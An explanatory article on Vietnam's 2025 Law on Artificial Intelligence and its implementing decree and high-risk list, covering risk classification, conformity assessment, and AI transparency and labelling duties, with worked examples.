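# Vietnam's 2025 Law on Artificial Intelligence

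## Where did the law come from, and what did it replace?

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence (Law No. 134/2025/QH15, the "AI Law") is the country's first statute devoted wholly to AI. The National Assembly, Vietnam's parliament, passed it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Its 35 articles sort AI systems into three levels of risk, require businesses to disclose when people are dealing with AI or AI-made content, and promise state support to domestic developers. The Ministry of Science and Technology (the "Ministry") drafted the law and leads its administration. The AI Law replaced a chapter on AI in a wider law on the digital technology industry, which the Assembly had passed in June 2025.

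### The law and the rules beneath it

Vietnamese legislation is ranked, and an act may not contradict one of higher rank. The National Assembly passes laws. Below laws are decrees, which the Government issues as a collective body to fill in a law's details, then decisions of the Prime Minister, then circulars of individual ministers. Decrees, decisions and circulars are quicker to write and change than laws because they don't need a vote in the Assembly.

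Much of the AI Law's working content is left to lower-ranking legal documents. In the English translation on the government's news portal, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 18 of the 35 articles end with a clause that assigns the details to the Government. These include the articles on risk classification, labelling, incident reports, conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements) and administrative penalties. The Prime Minister draws up the list of high-risk systems under Article 13, and the Minister of Science and Technology issues a national ethics framework under Article 26.

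The two most important of these lower acts are Decree No. 142/2026/ND-CP ("Decree 142"), which details how the law applies, and the Prime Minister's Decision No. 33/2026/QD-TTg ("Decision 33"), which lists 46 high-risk systems. Decree 142 took effect on 1 May 2026 and Decision 33 on 15 August 2026, so the AI Law was in force for two months without the decree and five and a half months without the list. A company that wanted to classify a new product in April 2026 had a one-sentence definition of high risk, some general criteria and the option of asking the Ministry for guidance.

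### Who and what the law covers

Article 1 covers the research, development, provision, deployment and use of AI systems. Its one exclusion is for AI activities that serve only national defence, security or cipher work (the encryption of state secrets). The Vietnamese original, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), also includes the word "only" (*chỉ*). On that wording, the law still covers a camera network that serves both a security agency and a city's traffic office, at least for its traffic work. Article 2 applies the law to Vietnamese and foreign organisations and individuals who take part in AI activities in Vietnam.

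Article 3 then defines five roles, and most of the law's duties depend on them:

- A developer designs, builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes all or part of a model or system, and directly controls its technical method, training data or parameters.
- A provider puts a system on the market or into use under its own name or brand, whoever built it.
- A deployer uses a system under its control in professional, commercial or service work. Personal, non-commercial use does not count.
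- A user interacts directly with a system or makes use of its output.
- An affected person is anyone, including an organisation, whose rights, health, property, reputation or access to services the system touches, directly or indirectly.

For example, a hospital might read chest scans with a tool that a Hanoi software firm built on a foreign laboratory's model and sells under its own brand. The laboratory is a developer, the software firm is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer. The radiologist is a user, and the patient is an affected person who may never see the tool. If the software firm fine-tuned the model, it is also a developer.

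### The chapter that lasted 59 days

Vietnam's earlier AI rules were in the *Law on Digital Technology Industry*, Law No. 71/2025/QH15, which the National Assembly passed on 14 June 2025. It is mainly an industrial-policy statute. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Vietnam Digital Technology Law*, described it as a framework for AI, semiconductors and digital assets that aims to support technology enterprises. Chapter IV, which covered AI, consisted of Articles 41 to 45.

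Article 3 of the earlier law defined an AI system as a machine-based system, with varying autonomy and adaptability, that infers from its inputs to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The AI Law keeps this definition almost word for word, leaving out only the closing sentence, which classed AI systems as digital technology products.

Article 43 set requirements for two kinds of system. A high-risk system was one that in certain uses could cause serious risk or harm to health, rights, public interests or social order. The article exempted systems that did narrow tasks of limited impact, helped people improve their own work, or checked work that people had already finished. The second kind, the "system with significant impacts", was a multi-purpose system with many users, many parameters and a large volume of data. The requirements for both kinds came under the same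 headings: technical requirements, transparency, data administration, supervision, security and "other necessary requirements".

Under the identification duty in Article 44, people interacting directly with an AI system had to be told so, unless they clearly knew already. AI-made digital products on a list to be issued by the Minister of Science and Technology had to carry a sign that users or machines could recognise. Article 45 divided the duties among developers, providers and deployers. Developers had to follow only the general principles in Article 41, such as transparency and human control. Providers had to follow those principles, the identification duty and the requirements for the two regulated classes. Deployers had to follow the class requirements and all the principles except the one on the capacity to control algorithms and models.

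Very little of the chapter could be applied without further rules when it took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 43 listed requirements only in outline, and the Government still had to set the details for each sector. The marking duty also depended on further rules, although VietNamNet's *Vietnam mandates AI-generated content labels starting in 2026* reported that AI-made digital products would have to carry markings from that day. The provisions that applied directly were the duty to tell people that they were talking to a machine, the general principles, and a broad ban in Article 12 on using AI against national interests, public order or people's rights.

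Article 33 of the AI Law repeals Chapter IV of the Digital Technology Industry Law and four of that law's other provisions: the definition of an AI system (Article 3, clause 9), the state policy on promoting AI (Article 4, clause 7), the ban on harmful AI uses (Article 12, clause 6), and one item in the list of information that the industry's national database holds (Article 34, clause 2, point d). Under its Article 34, the AI Law takes effect on 1 March 2026, except for the transitional rules in Article 35. Chapter IV was therefore in force for 59 days, from 1 January to 28 February 2026.

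The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners told clients in a note of 30 March 2026, *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence*, that the AI-related provisions of the Digital Technology Industry Law "continue to apply alongside" the new law. This is wrong about the regulatory provisions, which no longer apply under Article 33 of the AI Law. The provisions that remain are mostly support measures. For example, the earlier law still requires local authorities to help pay for skilled staff on AI projects, and Article 20 of the AI Law refers to it as a source of incentives. A company that reads the note literally might keep preparing for the earlier law's Article 43 requirements, which no longer exist.

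The repeal seems to leave a temporary gap in the rules for existing systems. Article 35 of the AI Law gives systems in operation before 1 March 2026 twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. A shop's chatbot that was running in January 2026 had to identify itself under the old Article 44. On a plain reading, that duty ended on 1 March 2026, and the equivalent duty in the new law does not apply to the chatbot until 1 March 2027.

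### From assignment to vote in about fifteen weeks

The Ministry received the task of writing a separate AI law in late August 2025, about ten weeks after the Assembly passed Chapter IV and four months before the chapter was to take effect. The newspaper Lao Động argued for a new law in *Artificial Intelligence Law helps Vietnam enter the race to master technology*, saying that personal-data risks, algorithmic errors, liability for harm and dependence on foreign technology were hard to control, and that businesses lacked a stable legal basis for investing in AI and testing it. Tran Van Son, deputy director of the Ministry's National Institute of Digital Technology and Digital Transformation, told the paper that a separate law was "inevitable".

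The argument about liability is sound, since Chapter IV had no rules on who pays for damage or what to do when a system fails. The argument about stability is harder to accept, because the state was replacing its AI rules before they had taken effect. Still, Chapter IV consisted largely of headings and gave investors little to plan around.

Public consultation ran from 29 September to 20 October 2025. Two new full drafts appeared during that period, dated 6 and 10 October, so comments prepared in the first week were soon based on an outdated text. The National Assembly's Standing Committee, which runs the Assembly's business between sessions, took up the bill in mid-November. The full Assembly received the bill on 21 November, debated it on 27 November and adopted it on 10 December.

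Of the 434 deputies reported to have taken part in the vote, 429, or nearly 99%, voted in favour. Reports also give the approval rate as 90.7%, which is the same 429 votes as a share of the Assembly's whole membership, about 473 deputies by that calculation. Most of the other 9.3% did not take part.

Both October drafts set 1 January 2026 as the starting date and repealed the earlier law's AI provisions from the same day. If that date had held, Chapter IV would never have applied. It applied for 59 days because the law that replaced it took effect two months later than the drafts proposed.

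### What the drafts contained and the law does not

Vietnamese officials named three foreign laws as models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a short list of practices and sets heavy requirements for high-risk systems and separate ones for general-purpose models. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, focuses its rules on "high-impact" systems and disclosure of generative AI, and also provides state support for industry. Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 mainly encourages research and use, and has no fines.

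The drafts of 6 October and 10 October, both titled *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), draw heavily on the EU model, and several of their parts have close EU counterparts. Each draft has 56 articles, compared with 35 in the adopted law.

| Point | 6 October draft | 10 October draft | AI Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unacceptable" risk level | Yes, and the Prime Minister could add to the banned list | Yes, without that power | No. Article 7 prohibits certain acts |
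| Duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, also for those who use the models | None |
| National AI Committee | Yes, at least 30% of members from outside the state | Yes, without the quota | No |
| Foreign activity that affects Vietnam | Covered | Covered | Covered only as AI activity in Vietnam |
| Internal and scientific research | Exempt | Exempt, with tighter terms for internal work | No exemption |
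| Right to an explanation | Yes | Yes, within a reasonable time | No. General information only |
| Ban on social scoring | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ceiling on fines | None | None | None |

Some of the cuts only moved detail from the law to lower-ranking rules. For example, the 6 October draft gave companies five working days to report a change in a system's risk level, a deadline that a decree can set instead. The omissions in the table go further, because no clause of the AI Law specifically calls for the Government to restore them. Except for ceilings on fines, which have a separate history, all of them were still in the text on 10 October and were removed in the two months before the vote.

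The drafts barred systems in the "unacceptable" class from the market. The 6 October draft limited this ban to commercial or large-scale use and allowed research in closed conditions, but the 10 October draft extended it to putting such a system into use "in any form". Article 7 of the adopted law prohibits types of conduct rather than a class of systems. It still forbids deceptive manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and dangerous fabricated content, but it now bans manipulation only if the deception is intentional and systematic and causes serious harm.

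The AI Law omits two explicit bans that appeared in its drafts. The first was on building large face-recognition databases through unlawful, untargeted collection of images from the internet or cameras. Article 7 still covers part of this, since it prohibits collecting data for AI in breach of data-protection law. The second was on social scoring by state agencies or companies, which the drafts described as rating people's social trustworthiness in ways that lead to unfair treatment in unrelated settings. The law has no direct equivalent of this ban, so anyone objecting to a particular scheme would have to show that it broke some other law or infringed someone's legitimate rights.

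General-purpose models, such as large language models, can do many tasks and serve as the base for other products. The 6 October draft required their providers to document training and testing, adopt a policy on intellectual property and inform the companies that build on their models. A model with "systemic risk" also needed adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail), continuous monitoring and incident reports. A model could fall into that class because of the amount of computation used to train it, its actual impact in Vietnam or a designation by the National AI Committee. The 10 October draft also barred companies from blaming someone else's model for the failures of their own product, and let the authorities order a non-compliant model with systemic risk off the Vietnamese market.

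General-purpose models appear in the adopted law only in Articles 16 and 18, as something for the state to invest in and develop. The chapter that the AI Law repealed had a class for very large multi-purpose systems, but the new law does not. A chatbot built on a general-purpose model must still meet the ordinary rules for its own risk level, but the company that trained the model has no special duties just because many products depend on it.

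The drafts put the Prime Minister at the head of a National AI Committee, with the Ministry as its permanent office. By 10 October, the committee's tasks included settling overlaps of authority between ministries. Under Article 30 of the AI Law, the Ministry instead takes the lead and other ministries must coordinate with it, which leaves such disputes to the Government as a whole. The law kept the single online portal that the committee's office was to run, and placed it under the Ministry.

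The 6 October draft covered foreign organisations whose AI work affected the Vietnamese market or users in Vietnam, wherever they did that work. Article 2 of the adopted law does not include this test. The law still covers foreign companies that offer a system in Vietnam, and Article 14 requires foreign providers of high-risk systems there to have a legal contact point in the country. It is doubtful whether the law covers a firm with no Vietnamese customers whose system is used abroad to screen Vietnamese job applicants. There was a good argument that the October draft covered such a firm, but that argument is much weaker under the final wording.

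The adopted text is stricter on research than the drafts. Both drafts exempted internal development and testing, as well as systems for scientific research, and the AI Law exempts neither. The practical difference may be modest, because the duties to classify a system, notify the Ministry and assess conformity all arise before a system goes into service, and a laboratory prototype may never reach that stage. The prohibitions in Article 7 still apply to a prototype, including the one on unlawfully collected training data. The adopted definition of a provider also omits the drafts' exception for open-source developers, under which a non-commercial release did not count as provision.

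Both drafts of the AI Law would have let a person affected by a high-risk system's decision ask for a reasonable account of how the system had reached it, including the sources of the data, the method of processing and the basis for the result. Article 14 of the final law replaces this with public information on how the system works in general and what its risks are. Someone refused a loan by a bank's system can learn what kind of system it is, but has no right under the AI Law to learn why it refused. The definition of an affected person broadened over the same two months. The drafts counted only individuals who were affected directly and significantly, while the law also covers organisations and indirect effects.

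Neither the 6 October draft nor the 10 October draft set ceilings on fines, so these entered the bill after 10 October, and the Assembly left them out of the text it adopted. Article 29 of the AI Law leaves the details of administrative penalties to the Government, much as the October drafts did. The 6 October draft encouraged liability insurance, and the 10 October draft required insurance or an equivalent financial guarantee for high-risk systems. The AI Law again only encourages insurance.

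## Which AI systems count as high-risk, and what must be done about them?

Article 9 of the AI Law sorts systems into three risk levels by the harm they could do. A high-risk system could significantly harm life, health, the legitimate rights and interests of people or organisations, the national or public interest, or national security. A medium-risk system could confuse, influence or manipulate its users because they can't tell that they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content. Every other system is low-risk. The level depends on how the system affects human rights, safety and security, which sector it is used in, how many users it has, and the scale of its effects.

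That definition is broad enough to cover software that ranks job applicants, which can harm their legitimate interests, and a route planner, which can kill someone by sending a lorry over a weak bridge. Decree 142 narrowed the high-risk class to a closed list. Under Article 6 of the decree, a system is high-risk if it is on the Prime Minister's list, medium-risk if it is not on the list but meets the decree's test for confusing or manipulating people, and low-risk otherwise (Nam Dương, *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, Lao Động). *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (Tilleke & Gibbins, 2026) likewise concludes that only listed systems carry the heavier duties.

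General criteria, such as a system's degree of automation or its connection to critical infrastructure, seem to guide the Prime Minister's choice of entries for the high-risk list, since Article 2 of Decision 33 cites them as the basis for the list. Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* could be read to mean that a system can also be high-risk by meeting these criteria without being on the list. If only listed systems count, then on a literal reading no system in Vietnam was high-risk in the months when the decree was in force without the list.

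### Classifying a system and notifying the Ministry

The provider must classify its own system before the system goes into use, and is legally responsible for the accuracy of the result. This duty covers a model only if it is a component of a particular AI system. A provider that can't determine the risk level may send its technical documents to the Ministry and ask for guidance. The Ministry also offers an optional electronic self-assessment tool.

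The procedure ends there for a low-risk system, although Article 10 encourages developers to publish basic information. A medium- or high-risk system needs a dossier. According to *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (Tilleke & Gibbins, 2026), the dossier describes the system and its purpose, its intended setting of use, the users it affects, its main input data and its risk-management measures. Providers have to supply only information they can lawfully obtain and control. They may use equivalent international documentation, and an impact assessment under data-protection law can replace the dossier or form part of it.

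The provider then notifies the Ministry of the classification through the national one-stop AI portal before the system goes into use. The portal automatically issues an identification code and an electronic confirmation. The procedure relies on self-declaration, so having a code doesn't mean that an official has checked the classification.

VietQ's *Thiết lập cổng dữ liệu quốc gia, phát triển hệ sinh thái* (2026) lists state-secret, defence and security systems among those exempt from notification on the portal, along with systems for the internal work of Communist Party bodies and political organisations. The AI Law itself excludes only defence, security and cipher work, so the decree exempts more systems from notification than the law does.

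A deployer inherits the provider's classification. If the deployer modifies the system, integrates it into something else or changes its function in a way that creates new or higher risks, the deployer must work with the provider to reclassify the system. Viet An Law warns start-ups that connecting their products to models from companies such as OpenAI can trigger this duty. Providers must also reclassify a system when a serious incident reveals a higher risk, or when new rules or the authorities require it.

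Authorities mostly check systems later. They inspect high-risk systems periodically, monitor medium-risk systems through reporting, random checks or independent assessment, and check low-risk systems mainly after an incident or complaint. If an authority finds a mistaken or dishonest classification, it can order a new one, demand more documents or suspend the system.

Decree 142 also excludes some systems from the upper levels. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, these may include internal-use systems, office-support tools, technical editing applications, some back-end processing, and AI in games, films and other creative work. To be excluded from the medium level, an editing tool must not create new content or alter the identity of its subject, and a non-public system must not release content to the public, even through an intermediary. A company that drafts internal memos with AI would therefore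 normally need no dossier, but it could lose the exclusion if it gave the same text to an agency to publish.

### Acts that the law bans at every risk level

Article 7 applies whatever the class of system. Besides two bans on deceptive content, it prohibits:

- misusing or taking over an AI system to break the law or infringe other people's legitimate rights
- developing, supplying or using a system for a purpose that another law already forbids
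- exploiting the weaknesses of vulnerable groups in order to harm them or others, including children, the elderly, ethnic minorities, people with disabilities and people without full legal capacity
- using data for AI in breach of the law on data, personal data, intellectual property or cybersecurity
- obstructing, disabling or falsifying the human oversight that the AI Law requires
- concealing information that the law requires people to disclose, or erasing or falsifying mandatory labels and warnings
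- exploiting research, testing, assessment or auditing to do something unlawful.

Several of these bans add little to existing law. Those concerning oversight and concealment add more, because they make evading the AI Law's own duties a separate violation.

### The 46 listed systems

The appendix to Decision 33 lists each system's name, a description with conditions, and a method of conformity assessment. The figures below come from the English text in the legal database LuatVietnam, *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

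| Sector | Entries | What they cover | Entries that need outside certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 3 | Self-study content from uncontrolled data, official grading and ranking, monitoring of learners' behaviour | 0 |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | Scoring and deciding applications, stopping benefits, distributing funds, inferring ethnicity or religion | 4 |
| Healthcare | 2 | Surgical and treatment robots | 1 |
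| Banking | 2 | High-value automated transactions, automated lending | 0 |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases | 1 |
| Transport | 31 | Automated driving, traffic control, infrastructure, aviation | 0 |

Aviation accounts for 25 of the 31 transport entries, which is more than half of the list. They range from air traffic control and collision avoidance to boarding gates and aircraft refuelling. The healthcare entries cover only robots. A tool that reads chest scans in a hospital is therefore not high-risk under the AI Law, although a wrong reading could kill a patient. Article 6 still calls for stricter risk management in healthcare and education and lets ministries set detailed rules for their sectors.

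About 33 of the 46 entries apply only if the system acts without human review, approval or confirmation. For example, a system that clears aircraft for landing is on the list only if no air traffic controller independently approves its decisions, so software that only advises the controller is not covered. This condition keeps the high-risk class small and gives companies a reason to keep people involved, but it also relies heavily on those people checking carefully. Most entries exclude a system if someone reviews or approves its output, without setting a standard for the time, information or authority the reviewer needs.

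Some high-risk entries can apply even when a person remains involved. The entry on scoring applications for ethnic policies covers systems whose scores officials use as a basis for their own decisions. The entry on official grading in schools applies even if a teacher signs off the marks. The entry on automated driving applies if either the vehicle needs no continuous human supervision or the system's decisions directly determine control actions that may affect safety. The second condition could arguably cover emergency braking in a car with an attentive driver.

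The list removes most of the uncertainty in Article 9 for a company that makes office software or a shopping app, because the company can see that its product isn't there. Companies in the six sectors still have to interpret terms such as "large scale" and "uncontrolled data sources". Most entries also list their conditions without "and" or "or", so it is not always clear whether a system must meet all of them.

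### Who assesses conformity

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes into service, and again after a significant change. For six of the 46 entries, a registered or recognised outside body must certify the system. For the other 40, the provider may assess the system itself or hire such a body.

The six are hard to explain by the amount of harm that the systems could do. Four are government systems that:

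- decide who receives benefits under ethnic policies
- stop or recover benefits on suspicion of fraud
- distribute budget funds
- classify people by ethnicity or religion for administrative measures.

The fifth is the court biometric system and the sixth is a type of medical robot. A provider may assess its own self-driving vehicle or air traffic control system, even though a failure could kill many people at once, possibly because aviation and vehicles already have their own safety regimes, which continue to apply alongside the AI Law.

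That reason doesn't explain the differences within a sector. A system that makes final decisions on ethnic-policy benefits needs outside certification, but one that makes final decisions on religious registration does not. The two healthcare entries have almost the same name, including in the Vietnamese summary, *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, 2026). The first allows self-assessment for fully autonomous surgical robots, while the second requires certification for robots that carry out a doctor's treatment order without confirmation of each adjustment. A robot could fit both descriptions, and the decision has no rule for choosing between them.

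The assessment has four steps, according to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026). The provider classifies the system and prepares initial technical documents, carries out or commissions the assessment, publishes the results on the portal, and then monitors the system in use. If an existing assessment covers some of the requirements, only the rest need further work.

It is much less clear what a system must achieve to pass its assessment. It must meet Article 14, which sets general duties but no numerical limits on errors or bias. Technical standards could set such limits, and Article 13 requires assessments to follow those standards where they exist. In May 2026 VCI Legal found it unclear which bodies were licensed to assess systems, and in June Tilleke & Gibbins were still waiting for guidance on assessment methods.

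### Duties after classification

Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training, testing and operating data, keep technical documents and logs, and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, by Nam Dương, reports that Decree 142 adds detail, for instance by requiring data to be representative enough to limit the risks that come from it. The provider must also tell deployers what the system is for, under what conditions it is safe and which risks remain.

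Deployers must keep to that purpose and those conditions, monitor the system, protect its data and maintain people's ability to intervene. If they detect a risk of serious harm, they must take the measures within their control and notify the provider and the authorities. Users must follow the operating procedures, must not tamper with the system's features, and must report incidents to the deployer. The transparency and incident-reporting duties also apply.

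Article 27 also requires state agencies that operate a high-risk system to write an impact assessment covering risks, control measures and human oversight, and to publish it except for secrets and personal data. Under the same article, AI may not replace the authority and responsibility of the officials who make decisions. But several entries in Decision 33 describe government systems that make final decisions with no official involved. An agency could complete the required assessment for such a system and still break Article 27 by using it.

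Providers and deployers must explain high-risk systems to the authorities, but Article 14 limits how much they must reveal. A provider must describe the system's purpose, its working principles in functional terms, the main types of input data and its risk controls. It need not disclose source code, detailed algorithms, model parameters or trade secrets for this purpose. But companies under inspection must provide system logs and training data under Article 28, and Article 31 requires officials to protect any source code and algorithms they receive.

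Article 15 sets lighter duties for medium- and low-risk systems, neither of which needs a conformity assessment. Medium-risk systems must meet the transparency rules, and their providers and deployers must account for them when authorities ask during an inspection or when there are signs of a problem. For low-risk systems, the duty to account applies only when there are signs of a legal violation or an effect on someone's legitimate rights.

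### Example: a bank's credit-scoring system

Suppose a Vietnamese bank uses AI to estimate whether applicants will repay a loan. Under the banking entry in Decision 33, the system is high-risk only if it makes the final decision, the bank acts on that decision without a credit officer's independent approval, and the loan reaches a threshold set by the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank.

| | Loan reaches the threshold | Loan is below the threshold |
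|---|---|---|
| System decides alone | High-risk, self-assessment allowed | Not high-risk |
| Credit officer independently approves | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |

In the three other cases, the system is probably low-risk if it works in the background, or medium-risk if applicants also interact with it and could mistake it for a person. An applicant for a small loan may therefore have less protection than an applicant for a large one, even if the small loan matters more to their household. Decision 33 gives no figure for the threshold.

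If a software firm sold the bank the system under the firm's own brand, the firm has to classify it. The firm may not know whether the bank will use a credit officer or how much it will lend. If the bank later removes the officer from large loans, it has to contact the firm and reclassify the system. A bank that kept an officer in name only and recorded approvals nobody had given might breach the ban on falsifying human oversight.

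### Deadlines

Decision 33 gives listed systems extra time to comply, depending on when they went into operation.

| Listed system | In operation | Must comply before |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, education and finance | Before 15 August 2026 | 1 September 2027 |
| Other sectors | Before 15 August 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
| Any sector | Within six months from 15 August 2026 | 1 March 2027 |

A system that goes into operation after those six months gets no extra time. The bank in the example would have until the end of August 2027 if its system was running in July 2026, but only until the end of February 2027 if it launched in October 2026. A bank that launches in early February 2027 gets a few weeks. An authority can suspend an existing system before its deadline if it finds a risk of serious harm.

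These dates give companies more time than the AI Law does. Article 35 gives extra time only to systems in operation before 1 March 2026, and Article 13 requires every other high-risk system to pass its assessment before going into service. Decision 33 extends the delay to systems that started later, even though a Prime Minister's decision ranks below a law. A company that follows the decision has a good practical defence. *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026) presents the dates to clients without mentioning the conflict with the law.

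### High-risk rules in the EU and South Korea

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Vietnam's list has no entries for employment or migration, and its only entry close to policing covers automated enforcement at transport hubs and major public infrastructure. A Vietnamese employer can let AI reject job applicants without human review and without meeting any of the high-risk duties. Vietnam does list many aviation systems, which have no real counterpart in the EU Act because it leaves aircraft and cars largely to separate safety laws.

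Vietnam and the EU also treat human review differently. In the EU, a system that assesses individuals' creditworthiness is high-risk whatever the size of the loan, and approval by a loan officer doesn't change that classification. Their certification rules are more similar, because the EU also lets providers assess most of the listed uses themselves.

South Korea's AI Basic Act defines "high-impact" AI as systems that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in certain fields, including energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring, loan screening and biometric analysis in criminal investigations. As in Vietnam, companies make the first judgement and can ask the ministry in charge to confirm it. The Korean fields are broad, so a company has to judge how serious its system's effects are, while a Vietnamese company mainly compares its product with the descriptions in the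 appendix.

The EU had planned to apply its duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. On that timetable, Vietnam's last deadline would fall three months before the EU's.

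## When must people be told that AI is involved?

Article 11 of the AI Law sets four transparency duties. Providers must build two of them into their systems, and deployers bear the other two, which concern the content they show the public. Tilleke & Gibbins treat the duties as applying to AI systems of every risk level.

| Duty | Who bears it | When it applies | Is text covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
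| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Provider | The system interacts directly with people | Yes, for example in a chatbot |
| Mark output in machine-readable form | Provider | The system generates audio, images or video | No |
| Notify the public | Deployer | AI-made or AI-edited content could confuse people about whether events or persons are real | Yes |
| Attach a clearly recognisable label | Deployer | Audio, images or video imitate a real person's appearance or voice, or recreate real events | No |

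Article 11 requires AI systems to be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI. The firm that sells a chatbot, for example, has to build this in, and a shop that installs the chatbot doesn't have to write its own notice. But both must keep the information available for as long as they provide the service, so the shop can't switch the notice off. Unlike the earlier Digital Technology Industry Law, Article 11 makes no exception for people who clearly know already, although another law could create one.

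Machine-readable marks let a platform, a newsroom or an inspector check whether a file came from an AI system. Article 11 leaves text out of the marking requirement without giving a reason, but text is much harder to mark. Anyone can copy the words without the file, and a statistical pattern in the word choice weakens when someone rewrites the text. A fabricated news report may therefore carry no technical trace, so its readers depend on the deployer to be honest about using AI.

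The deployer's two duties overlap. An AI-made photograph of a real flood needs a label, while an invented written interview with a minister needs only a notice. A cartoon dog that sings in a pop star's voice seems to need a label even though nobody would mistake it for the star, because Article 11 doesn't require that an imitation be likely to confuse people. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Mandatory labels required for AI-generated content* mentions such a requirement in its summary of Decree 142, but it may apply only to recreated events. Viet An Law lists both imitations and recreated events without the requirement.

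Decree 142 also widens the law's notice duty. It requires a notice if content could confuse people about its origin, as well as about events or people. A website that sells AI-made landscapes as hand-painted could therefore need a notice, even though the pictures show no person or real event.

### Marks, labels and exceptions

The Shiv's *Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* listed a technical standard for labelling among the things missing from the law. Decree 142 fills only part of that gap, because it accepts several kinds of machine-readable mark without choosing a format. Tilleke & Gibbins and VCI Legal between them name four:

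- metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the content
- a digital signature, a cryptographic seal that shows who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since
- a watermark, a pattern hidden in the image or sound itself
- a fingerprint, a code that software calculates from the content and compares with a register.

The law also accepts equivalent methods. The accepted methods differ a lot in durability. Metadata often disappears when someone takes a screenshot or a website compresses an upload, while a good watermark may survive both. Yet adding a line of metadata seems to satisfy the law as fully as using a robust watermark.

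Deployers have similar freedom over labels and notices. A label can go on the content itself, in a title, caption or description, on a platform's interface or in an audio announcement. People must be able to recognise it easily, before or when they reach the content, and its design must not obscure what the content is or seriously interfere with the content's use.

The decree makes four exceptions:

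- technical edits that only improve the quality of audio, images or video and don't change their nature or context
- AI help with spelling, grammar, summaries, paraphrasing or translation, if the meaning of the text stays the same
- content for internal use that an organisation doesn't release to the public
- unreleased content from research, development or testing in a controlled environment.

The exception for text is broad enough that a company could have AI rewrite a whole article without notice, provided the meaning stayed the same. The exception for images is harder to apply, since software that sharpens a blurred face may add features the camera didn't record. The deployer has to judge whether that changes the nature of the picture.

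Films, performances and other creative works must still be labelled, but the rule is lighter. The label must not spoil the work, and it may appear in the opening section, the title sequence, the end credits, a description or accompanying material.

The Ministry opened consultation on the draft decree on 9 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology opened consultation on Decree No. 2026/ND-CP*. The outline of the labelling rules changed little after that. The draft TechNode Global described already included the duty to disclose AI, the stricter rule for imitations, the allowance for art and the exception for internal use. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) notes that the final decree lets deployers choose the display format. The Ministry may issue technical guidance on labelling, but the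 guidance can't add obligations.

A waiver of fines for first violations during the transition period was later dropped. In a letter of 20 May 2026, BSA's *Quan ngại của Cộng đồng Doanh nghiệp Hoa Kỳ* (2026), five US business groups asked the Prime Minister to restore it and to accept hidden marks as an alternative to visible labels. They argued that hidden marks are more durable, while people can easily remove or cover visible labels and stop noticing them when there are too many. The point about removal is fair, but ordinary viewers can't learn anything from a hidden mark unless other software reads it and displays the result. The Government also couldn't grant the request on hidden marks in full by amending the decree, because the law itself requires a clearly recognisable label on imitations of real people.

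The groups' request for an exception where content is obviously AI-made is more persuasive, since labelling the singing dog protects nobody. They also argued that whoever publishes content should label it, because toolmakers can't monitor every prompt or track every file. Decree 142 already partly does this. When several parties handle content, whoever creates or edits it must pass on the necessary information, and whoever releases it to the public must make the disclosure.

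VCI Legal told clients that the labelling duties applied from 1 May 2026 with no grace period. That is correct for new systems, but a decree can't remove the extra time that Article 35 of the law gives existing ones. A deployer would still be unwise to rely on that extra time to delay labelling, because Article 35 concerns systems and the label goes on content.

### Example: an advertisement with a cloned voice

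Suppose a Vietnamese drinks company uses a foreign company's voice-cloning tool to generate an advertising song in a real singer's voice.

The maker of a voice-cloning tool is its provider if it offers the tool in Vietnam under its own name. It must then make sure users know they are dealing with AI and put a machine-readable mark in the audio. The tool is probably medium-risk, because listeners could mistake a cloned voice for a real one, so the toolmaker must also notify the Ministry of the classification. Voice cloning isn't on the high-risk list, so the toolmaker doesn't need a legal contact point in Vietnam, and the authorities may have nobody in the country to approach if the marks are missing.

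A drinks company that uses an AI clone of a singer's voice in an advertisement is the deployer and must label the advertisement. A caption would be enough for a video, but a radio version would need a spoken announcement. This duty applies even if the singer consented. Without consent, the company might also breach Article 7's ban on the unlawful use of data. If the singer had recorded the song and the company had used AI only to remove background noise, the advertisement would need no label. If an advertising agency made the song, the agency must tell the company that the voice is a clone.

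An ordinary viewer can share the advertisement with friends without adding a label, because personal, non-commercial use doesn't make her a deployer. But she may not crop out the existing label, since Article 7 forbids anyone to erase or falsify mandatory labels. The article doesn't specify whether the erasure has to be deliberate, which matters to websites that automatically strip metadata when they compress uploads.

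The same definition of a deployer leaves a fan who clones the singer's voice for fun and posts the result with no clear duty to label it. Article 15 requires users of medium-risk systems to follow the rules on notices and labels, but Article 11 doesn't require users to attach a label.

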